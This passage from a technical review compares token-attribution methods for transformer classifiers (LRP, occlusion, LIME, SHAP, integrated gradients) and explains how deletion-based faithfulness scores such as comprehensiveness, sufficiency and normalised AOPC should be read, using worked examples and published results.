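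As with DecompX, the drawback of holding the attention weights constant is that the scores leave out a word's effect on those weights. AttnLRP, a later variant, sends half the relevance through the attention weights and half through the value vectors. Early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). *Revisiting LRP* identifies the attribution of relevance to word positions as missing. A transformer's input combines information about a word with information about its place in the text, so part of a word's score may belong to its position.

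LRP and DeepLIFT scores also depend on how a programmer arranges the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, AttnLRP's rule of equal halves assigns them 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks with identical outputs for every input should receive identical explanations, a requirement known as implementation invariance. Integrated gradients meet it. Reordering a multiplication hardly changes a network's reasoning, so it should not change the explanation, even if networks with different reasoning deserve different explanations.

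### Occlusion

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one token at a time and records the change:

score_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

A perturbation score needs no access to the model's internals. "Removing" a token may mean deleting it, replacing it with a mask or unknown-word token, or blocking attention to it. In the fraud message, removing "suspended" leaves (0, 1). The output is still 1, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. "Verify" also scores 0.

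Because occlusion measures an actual change in output, You et al. used it as the reference for judging faster methods on BERT, measuring how well each method's scores correlated with occlusion scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked, and calculated the difference between the two average outputs. A larger difference means the ranking better separates important from unimportant tokens. In the table, CP-LRP is the variant that holds attention weights constant.

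| Method | Correlation, sentences | Correlation, full reviews | Gap, sentences | Gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP agreed with occlusion much better than AttnLRP did, mostly because the two methods treat the middle and later layers differently. But on full reviews, both LRP variants produced a gap about twice as large as occlusion did. This is probably because a long review repeats its verdict, so removing any one statement of it has little effect on the classifier's output, and occlusion gives all of them low scores.

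Integrated gradients did badly on both datasets. They had ranked above input times gradient in the DecompX comparison, so the poor result may depend on details such as the baseline. Still, the result shows that a method can satisfy completeness and implementation invariance yet give a user little information about how removing words affects the classifier's output.

Removing words in pairs would reveal the redundancy in the fraud message, because the output drops from 1 to 0 when both cues are removed. But a text of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs, and the test would still fail if there were three redundant cues.

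### LIME

LIME removes many random combinations of words and fits a simple model to the results. It goes through four steps:

1. Draw random masks. Each mask z is a list of ones and zeros that records which words to keep.
2. Run the classifier on each masked text.
3. Weight each masked text by its similarity to the original, so that texts with few words missing count for more.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φ_i·z_i that minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², usually with a penalty that limits the number of words with non-zero scores.

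The fitted coefficients φ_i are the attribution scores. The fraud message has only four possible masks, so the fit can use all of them. The table shows the results of fitting without a penalty for two sets of weights.

| Cues kept | Output | Equal weights | Weights favouring similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "suspended" only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "verify" only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
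| **Fitted score per cue** | | **0.5** | **0.2** |

If the weight on the empty message falls to zero, so do the scores, because the other three outputs are all 1. LIME's scores can therefore fall anywhere between occlusion's 0 and integrated gradients' 0.5, depending on the similarity measure. The linear model also fits imperfectly. With equal weights, it predicts 1.25 for the full message, but the actual output is 1.

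### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to text, they start from an empty message and add the words back one at a time. Each word receives the change in output at the moment it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If v(S) is the output when only the words in set S are present, the score of word i among N words is:

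φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and the factorials give the probability that exactly those words are added before i. In the fraud message, "suspended" raises the output from 0 to 1 in the order where it is added first, and changes nothing in the order where it is added second. Its average effect is 0.5, and the same is true of "verify". Occlusion measures only the effect of adding the word last, when the rest of the message is already there.

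Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions together: the scores add up to the total change in the output, interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes the output gets zero, and a word's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each. The developer still has to decide how to represent an absent word, because the conditions don't specify it.

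Exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, and a 30-word message already has more than a billion. KernelSHAP estimates the values with the same kind of regression as LIME, but with a particular weight for each mask that keeps |z| of the N words:

π(z) = (N − 1) / [C(N, |z|) · |z| · (N − |z|)]

Here C(N, |z|) is the number of masks that keep |z| words. For ten words, a mask that keeps one word or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014, or one seventieth as much. Unlike LIME, which favours masks close to the full text, KernelSHAP gives the same weight to masks equally close to the empty text. The formula gives infinite weight to the full and empty texts, so in practice the linear model must match the classifier's output on both exactly.

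For two cues, each one-word mask has a weight of 1 / (2 × 1 × 1) = 0.5. The intercept must be 0 and the scores must add up to 1. Under these constraints, the regression minimises 0.5(1 − φ₁)² + 0.5(1 − φ₂)², which gives each cue a score of 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recount that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proved that the regression gives exact Shapley values if it uses every mask.

### What the zeros and the halves mean

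The gradient score is 0 because a tiny change to one cue, with the other in place, would not change the output. The occlusion score is 0 because the classifier would still flag the message if only that word were removed. Both words are still relevant, since removing them together changes the output from 1 to 0.

The method compares the full message with an empty one, attributes the output's rise of 1 to the two cues together, and divides the credit equally, so each cue scores 0.5. A fraud analyst could easily misread these scores as meaning that removing one of the words would halve the output.

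Comparing the redundant classifier with two others shows what each kind of score can detect. One, f = x1·x2, requires both cues, and the other, f = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, adds 0.5 for each cue.

| Classifier | Output with one cue | Output with both | Gradient and occlusion, per cue | Integrated gradients and Shapley values, per cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both cues are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
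| Each cue adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for all three classifiers. Occlusion gives different scores, but they add up to 0, 2 and 1, so they can't serve as shares of the output. Occlusion suits a developer who wants to know what would change the decision, while a method with completeness is better for accounting for the whole score. A single score per word can't fully describe how words act together.

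Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the entire output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer over the other.

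### Choices that change the scores

**The baseline input.** If the fraud message's baseline were (1, 0), a message that already contains "suspended", both cues would score 0 under integrated gradients, because the output is 1 for both the baseline and the message. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. No real text has this embedding, but they argue that it can reasonably represent no information because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. They also advise checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero. If a fraud classifier gives the baseline a probability of 0.3 and the message 0.9, the scores explain only the difference of 0.6.

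The baseline can also be a mask token, a padding token or an average over many real texts. Sarpong and Commey report evidence that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most scores for the same model and input. They don't consider this an error as long as the researcher states the baseline. Researchers who use perturbation methods face the same choice when they replace a removed word.

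**Collapsing an embedding to one number.** In a real transformer, gradient methods produce several hundred values per token, one per embedding dimension. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, sum these values and then normalise the totals. Another option is the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose one token has values of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sums are −0.1 and 0.3, but their norms are 0.54 and 0.17, so the norm reverses the ranking and removes the first token's negative sign. It also breaks completeness. The norm makes more sense for plain gradients, whose values don't represent contributions and have no meaningful total.

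A tokenizer might split "metformin" into "met", "form" and "in". With a method that has completeness, adding the scores of the pieces gives a word score and keeps the total correct. Averaging them instead lowers the scores of long words, which in clinical text are often drug names and diagnoses. Occlusion can give different results depending on whether it removes pieces or whole words. If the classifier can recognise the drug from any two pieces, removing one piece at a time gives all three a score near zero, while removing the whole word may change the prediction completely. Shapley values for whole words can also differ from the summed values of their pieces.

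**The number of integration steps.** Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at m evenly spaced points. For each fraud cue the average is (m − 1)/(2m), which gives these results:

| Steps | Score per cue | Sum (exact value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.498 | 0.997 |

With one step, integrated gradients is the same as input times gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5 percent of the change in the model's output from the baseline, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Developers can use completeness as a check: if the scores don't add up to this change, they should increase the number of steps. A correct sum doesn't guarantee that every score is accurate, since errors can cancel.

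**Sampling noise.** LIME and KernelSHAP draw masks at random, so two runs on the same message can rank its words differently. When Shapley values are estimated from random orders of arrival, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Long documents make the problem worse because a regression with 500 words has more than 500 unknowns, and with fewer masks than unknowns, the data can't determine the scores without a penalty or some other assumption. Repeating the method with different random seeds shows how much of a ranking is noise.

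### What the methods cost

A forward pass is one run of the classifier. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as one or two forward passes. It also takes more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate values. The table compares the methods for a text of N tokens, with m integration steps and M random masks.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example: N = 500, m = 50, M = 1,000 |
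|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | m | m | 50 forward, 50 backward |
| Occlusion | N + 1 | 0 | 501 forward |
| LIME | M | 0 | 1,000 forward |
| KernelSHAP | M + 2 | 0 | 1,002 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^N | 0 | about 3 × 10^150 forward |

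Occlusion's computing time grows faster with text length than the table suggests, because a longer text requires more passes and each pass takes longer. The masked copies are independent, though, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. With an encoder, a thousand passes are practical for a disputed loan or a single audit, but the computing time adds up over millions of messages a day. Of the methods here, only perturbation methods work on a hosted model that returns just probabilities.

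Toolkits often substitute variants that need less computation but keep the original method's name. For example, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) implement SHAP in *EvalxNLP* as Partition SHAP instead of KernelSHAP. They compared eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, using four measures of faithfulness. The plain gradient, one of the methods that need the least computation, did best on two measures, and LIME and DeepLIFT did best on one each. SHAP agreed best with the passages people had marked, which is a measure of plausibility. In their text, they nevertheless describe DeepLIFT as the most faithful method, particularly on the two measures where the plain gradient did best.

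## Deletion tests and how to read their scores

Most comparisons of explanation methods so far rely on deletion tests. The change in output that a deletion test measures depends on the classifier as well as the explanation's ranking, so a score of 0.25 can be close to the best possible on one model and poor on another.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most later work uses the definitions of DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

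comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the prediction depends on the rationale, removing the rationale should lower the probability a lot, so higher comprehensiveness is better. Keeping only the rationale should lower the probability very little, so lower sufficiency is better. The invented pneumonia classifier gave the full note a probability of 0.94. The table adds invented probabilities for two rationales, each given to the classifier alone.

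| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form header | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| "cough" | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Both scores can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model is more confident without the words that supposedly supported its prediction, which counts against the explanation. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, which counts in the explanation's favour.

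The test needs a rule about rationale length, because a rationale containing the whole text gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero. DeYoung and colleagues first cut each ranking at the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also scored the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens and averaged the results to get the AOPC. If removing these shares lowers the probability by 0.04, 0.24, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.64, the average is 0.38. The published formula also includes a sixth term, for removing nothing, which lowers the result to 0.32.

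Conventions like this differ between papers, so readers should check them before comparing scores from two papers. The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of tokens. ERASER's articles on clinical trials average 4,761 tokens, so 1 percent is about 48 tokens. Its sentence pairs average 16 tokens, so 1 percent is less than one token and the software has to round.

Edin and colleagues use a finer version that removes one token at a time until none are left:

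AOPC = (1/N) · Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens in the order)]

Here N is the number of tokens and f is the model's output. The test measures comprehensiveness if it removes the highest-ranked tokens first, and sufficiency if it removes the lowest-ranked first. The second order measures sufficiency because it keeps the top-ranked tokens in the text longest.

### The random baseline

Removing words at random also lowers the probability, and keeping a random half of a text often preserves much of the prediction. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a random ranking on the same model. DeYoung and colleagues gave every token a random score, ran the same tests, and averaged over ten runs. The table shows their results for BERT-based classifiers.

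| Ranking | Film reviews: compr. | Film reviews: suff. | Claim checking: compr. | Claim checking: suff. | Sentence inference: compr. | Sentence inference: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

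Attention's sufficiency on claim checking was 0.122, the same as a random ranking's, so it did no better than chance. Its score on film reviews was only slightly better, at 0.097, but it was far better than chance on that task. On sentence inference, its sufficiency was worse than chance. LIME beat the random ranking on both scores in all three tasks. On plausibility, attention did best in the film reviews, where it agreed most closely with the passages people had marked.

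On the two tasks with the longest documents, DeYoung and colleagues had to use weaker classifiers that were not transformers. No method's comprehensiveness reached 0.05 on either task. When a classifier is poor at its task, its predictions may depend little on any particular words, so any ranking of them would score low.

### Correct explanations with different scores

The random baseline doesn't remove the classifier's influence on the score. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this influence with two linear models, here called A and B:

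A = 0.2x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.1x3 + 0.4x4

B = 0.0x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.7x3 + 0.2x4

Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. The text contains all four words, so both models output 1.0. In a linear model, a word contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are the correct attribution scores. The table shows the total drop in output after each removal, with words removed in the order of these scores.

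| Model and order | 1 word removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| A, lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| B, highest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B, lowest first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are exactly right, but the explanation of B scores better on comprehensiveness (0.90 against 0.75) and sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50). The difference comes entirely from the models, because A spreads its reliance over four words while B relies mostly on one. Even a wrong explanation of B can score better on comprehensiveness than the correct explanation of A. If a method swaps the order of B's two most important words, the falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.775, still above A's 0.75.

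Subtracting the random baseline doesn't solve the problem. The average AOPC over all possible deletion orders is 0.625 for both models, so the correct explanation scores 0.125 above chance on A and 0.275 above on B.

The way a model combines words also affects the scores. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of deleting words for two models that treat four words as two pairs, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. In the first model, either word in a pair is enough to earn the pair's value, and the best possible scores are 0.6 for comprehensiveness and 0.325 for sufficiency. In the second, both words are necessary, and the best scores are 0.925 and 0.65. The scores differ because deleting one word from a pair removes the pair's whole value if both words are necessary, but changes nothing if either is enough.

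The three fraud classifiers with two cues are a simpler case. The AOPC is 0.5 if either cue is enough, 0.75 if each cue adds half, and 1.0 if both are necessary. Deleting either cue first gives the same score, so no explanation could improve any of these scores.

Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few words may be a good property in a model. They think researchers should measure it separately, for instance using the entropy of the attribution scores, which is low when a few words account for most of the total attribution.

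Instead of averaging probabilities, some researchers remove the top-ranked tokens until the predicted class changes, as Serrano and Smith did with attention weights, and report how many removals it took. A lower count is better. This variant suits users who care only about the decision, but it ignores any change in probability that leaves the decision the same. Edin and colleagues suspect that it also favours models that rely on few words, and their linear examples support this. With a decision threshold of 0.5, B changes its decision after one removal, when its output drops to 0.3. A needs two, because its output is still 0.6 after the first.

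### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score to the range that is possible for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can produce. They are 0.50 and 0.75 for model A, and 0.35 and 0.90 for model B. After normalisation, the correct explanations get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency on both models. The wrong explanation of B gets (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or 0.77. For the two-cue fraud classifiers, the limits are equal, so the normalised score is undefined, which is reasonable because neither ranking is better than the other.

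Finding the limits takes the most computation. An exhaustive search tries every deletion order, and a 12-word text has 479 million of them, so Edin and colleagues used it only on texts of up to 12 words. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds an order one token at a time. At each step it extends the best partial orders with every remaining token, scores the results, and keeps the best B, where B is the beam size. The search runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower.

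For a text of N tokens, ordinary AOPC takes N runs of the model, while beam search with beam size B takes about B × N². With a beam size of 5, a 100-token text took about a minute on an A100 GPU, and a 512-token text about ten minutes. Researchers can reuse the limits for every explanation method they test on the same model and texts. To choose a beam size, Edin and colleagues keep doubling it until the limits stop changing. Five was enough for most datasets, but models that sort news by topic needed 1,000. The team suspects these models' predictions change only when several words are deleted together, so a narrow search misses the right combinations. If the search misses the best deletion order, the upper limit will be too low and an explanation could score above 1.

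The limits varied widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw comprehensiveness score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues ranked models and explanation methods before and after normalising to see whether it changed the conclusions. The table gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

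| Dataset | Models, compr. | Methods, compr. | Models, suff. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Film review sentences | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Full film reviews | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Sentence inference | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| News topics | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The order of the methods changed little, but the order of the models often changed a good deal, especially on sufficiency for reviews. The figures for models are coarse in the last two rows because Edin and colleagues had only three models for each of those tasks, so swapping one neighbouring pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.33.

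The methods mostly kept their order because, for a given model and text, normalising subtracts one number from every method's score and divides the results by another. The order can change only in the average over many texts, because texts with a narrow range count for more after normalising.

This objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to comparisons of several methods on one model, such as the earlier results for DecompX. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever researchers compare models, even two copies of the same architecture trained from different random seeds.

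Normalising does not fix the other weaknesses of deletion tests. Removing words can take away useful context or produce inputs unlike the training data, and each test measures only one kind of dependence between the explanation and the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, recommends treating deletion tests as specific diagnostics and considering them alongside other properties of an explanation.

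### Comparing explanations across models

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC across models. Researchers often do this when they modify a classifier to make its explanations more faithful, since the obvious test is to compare scores before and after the change. However, the modified classifier is a different model from the original.

**Explanation-guided training.** In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, one of the eleven studies, Li, He and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT with extra penalties that made its predictions less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. During training, they also masked the tokens with the lowest integrated gradients and pushed the attention weights towards the integrated gradients. They compared this model with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, using five explanation methods and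 a random ranking. Their sufficiency score is reversed, so higher is better on both measures.

| Dataset and score | Random, ordinary → modified | Integrated gradients, ordinary → modified | DeepLIFT, ordinary → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, sufficiency | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.71 |
| Film sentences, comprehensiveness | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Instrument reviews, sufficiency | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.21 → 0.82 |
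| Instrument reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.29 → 0.56 |

On instrument reviews, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but nearly all of the gain came from the model, since the random ranking also rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Comprehensiveness fell for both, with integrated gradients staying just 0.03 above the random ranking.

DeepLIFT's gains are much larger than the changes in the random ranking. For instrument reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.03 above the random ranking's on the ordinary model and 0.40 above it on the modified model. DeepLIFT therefore separates important words from unimportant ones much better on the modified model. Its scores did not necessarily become more accurate, though, because the modified model's training discourages reliance on low-ranked words and may have made the model more like B than A.

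Li and colleagues scale their scores by dividing them by the fall in probability for an empty rationale. This corrects for how far the output can fall, but it would not help with models A and B, since both models' outputs fall from 1 to 0 when all the words are removed.

When Li and colleagues left out the penalties for sensitivity, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness on film sentences dropped from 0.52 to 0.17, below the ordinary model's 0.25. Leaving out the guidance from explanations lowered it only to 0.44, so the improvement in scores depended mainly on those penalties. The modified models also did better on a check that involves no deletion. When tokens were ranked by attention times gradient, the average overlap between the top quarter of tokens in different training runs rose from 0.36 to 0.49.

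In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed offsets from BERT and multiplied the output of each linear layer by a power of the cosine between the input and the weights. Each layer then responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. For a given text, the model's computation reduces to a linear function, so the model provides its own attribution scores. After fine-tuning, accuracy was about the same as ordinary BERT's on two tasks and 4.2 points lower on film reviews.

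Wang and colleagues report that these built-in explanations score an average of 14.6 points higher on comprehensiveness than the strongest post-hoc method on ordinary BERT. This compares explanations of different models, but they also applied the post-hoc methods to the B-cos model, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
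| Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| Built-in explanation, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

On the same model, the average lead is 8.7 points, so about 60 percent of the advantage remains. The built-in explanations also had the best sufficiency in all three tasks. The evidence is incomplete because DecompX, which was among the strongest methods on ordinary BERT, has no result on the B-cos model.

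Among the other methods, changing the model raised LIME's comprehensiveness by 13 to 19 points and lowered that of Shapley values estimated from random orders by 5 to 28 points. A change in the range of possible scores can't easily explain both results, so some methods probably suit the new architecture better than others.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test without deletion. They joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell in the passage from that class. The built-in explanations scored highest on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews they scored 70.3, slightly below the 71.3 of Shapley values on ordinary BERT. The results support using the built-in explanations once someone has chosen a B-cos model, but give weaker support for the claim that these explanations are more faithful than the best explanations of an ordinary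 model.

**Pruned attention layers.** In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from generative models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to make them more efficient to run. They tested five models on eight datasets with LIME and KernelSHAP. Removing eight layers often reduced accuracy only slightly. They concluded that explanations became less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method.

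The scores did not always decline steadily. The table follows LIME on Llama-3 as it answers yes/no questions about a passage.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Tropeano and colleagues point out that pruning can make a model less confident, which tends to lower both scores. That may explain many of their results, but not the second row of this table, where comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose. The raw scores in that row are compatible with two explanations. LIME may have ranked the words badly after the first layer was removed, or the pruned model may have spread its reliance over more words, as model A does, which would have worsened the scores even if LIME's ranking was exactly right.

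The finding that accuracy is a poor guide to deletion scores still holds despite the objection, because it doesn't depend on why the scores change. An organisation that prunes a classifier should therefore test its explanations again. Showing that pruning makes LIME and KernelSHAP less faithful would require normalised scores, or at least a random ranking for each pruned model.

**Debiased legal classifiers.** El Kacemi and colleagues tried to make their classifier of human rights cases fairer by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. The penalty pushes apart the representations of opposite words for warmth and competence, which one psychological theory uses to describe stereotypes. Neither accuracy nor the disparity between groups changed reliably. Sufficiency got worse in all five training runs, and they concluded that the explanations had become less faithful.

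| Tokens kept | SHAP, ordinary | SHAP, debiased | Integrated gradients, ordinary | Integrated gradients, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.168 |
| 5 percent | 0.128 | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.195 |
| 10 percent | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.124 | 0.257 |

The ordinary model's scores suggest that the test is a poor measure of the rankings. Keeping 10 percent of the tokens instead of 1 percent, or about 51 instead of 5 in a 512-token document, hardly improved the score, and on the debiased model it made the score worse. With at least 90 percent of the text masked, the score may mostly reflect the difference between the model's outputs for a nearly blank document and the real one. The penalty could change that difference without affecting the quality of the explanations.

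The agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients doesn't resolve this objection, because El Kacemi and colleagues applied both methods to the same pair of models. The SHAP rankings are also likely to be noisy, because KernelSHAP used 128 masks per document, far fewer than the number of tokens it had to score. Comprehensiveness, meanwhile, hardly changed.

In a control experiment, El Kacemi and colleagues paired the same words at random, and sufficiency at 5 percent worsened by about as much, from 0.123 to 0.162. The change therefore comes from pushing word representations apart in general, not from anything specific to stereotypes. It is a repeatable effect of the training on how the model responds to masked text. Testing ten random rankings at the three lengths would show how much of the effect is related to the explanations, and would add only 30 model runs per document.

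## Deletion tests on inputs unlike the training data

The damaged texts in a deletion test may be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning ones unlike the data the model learned from. If so, a fall in probability may come from the strangeness of the text, and not from the loss of evidence. The objection has four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a classifier on complete texts.
2. Deletion tests run it on texts with many of their words missing.
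3. Nothing in the training data settles how the model should respond to such texts, so its output depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights.
4. A fall in probability therefore doesn't establish that the missing words were evidence for the prediction.

BERT-type models see mask tokens in pretraining, but usually with only 12 or 15 percent of a text masked. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning probably also makes models forget the mask token. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way and then masked every token in the test texts. The models did worse than always picking the most common class would, which supports the third step.

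Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the usual form of the last step. They argue that, with a single trained model, the probability clearly fell because someone replaced the words. A model with masked texts in its training data might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

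Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs it also reflects the developer's settings and the random seed. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in fine-tuning. Suppose the model gives "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the word's score is the drop in that probability when it is masked. If the model trained with one seed gives the mask token 0.90, "great" scores 0.05. If the model trained with another seed gives it 0.15, "great" scores 0.80, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

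Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different seeds, but none of their experiments isolates the seed's effect on explanations. They support that part of their case with reasoning and with earlier findings that seeds affect results even for ordinary inputs.

Comparing an explanation method with a random ranking removes some of the problem of unusual inputs, because deleting the same number of random words also makes a text unlike the training data. The comparison doesn't remove all of the problem, because a text without its verbs may be more unusual than one without its commas.

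### Ways to remove a word

Suppose a test has to remove "no" from "no evidence of pneumonia". It can do so in several ways:

- **Deletion** leaves "evidence of pneumonia", a perfectly normal phrase with the opposite meaning. It also moves every later word one position forward.
- **A mask token** keeps the length and the positions, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use mask tokens.
- **A zero vector** replaces the word's embedding with zeros.
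- **Attention masking** stops the other positions from drawing on the word. Software uses the same mechanism to hide padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length.
- **Refilling** uses a language model to suggest words for the gap and averages the classifier's output over the suggestions. The text looks natural, but the likeliest suggestion here may be "no", which would make the word seem unimportant.

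These operations define a word's absence differently. In Sarpong and Commey's terms, refilling estimates a conditional value, the expected output given the remaining words. A mask token substitutes a fixed reference. In general, the two approaches agree only if the inputs are statistically independent, but words in a sentence depend on each other.

Hase and colleagues compared all five operations on BERT and RoBERTa models for sentence inference and film review sentences. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured accuracy, treating a smaller drop as a sign that the input was closer to the training data. Mask tokens and attention masking lowered accuracy the least. The largest gap between the better of these two and the third-best operation ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 points across models and datasets. On film sentences, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to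 10.5 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than attention masking did.

Refilling was often more than 10 points worse than the best operation and took over ten times as long. This is surprising, given how natural refilled text looks, but the comparison was uneven. Hase and colleagues used one random selection of words to remove for refilling but took a majority vote over ten for the other operations, which let the classifier see more of each text. A language model can also insert false evidence, such as "dull" where the reviewer wrote "superb", so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the input was less like the training data.

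For a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning, they recommend mask tokens or attention masking.

### Retraining after removal

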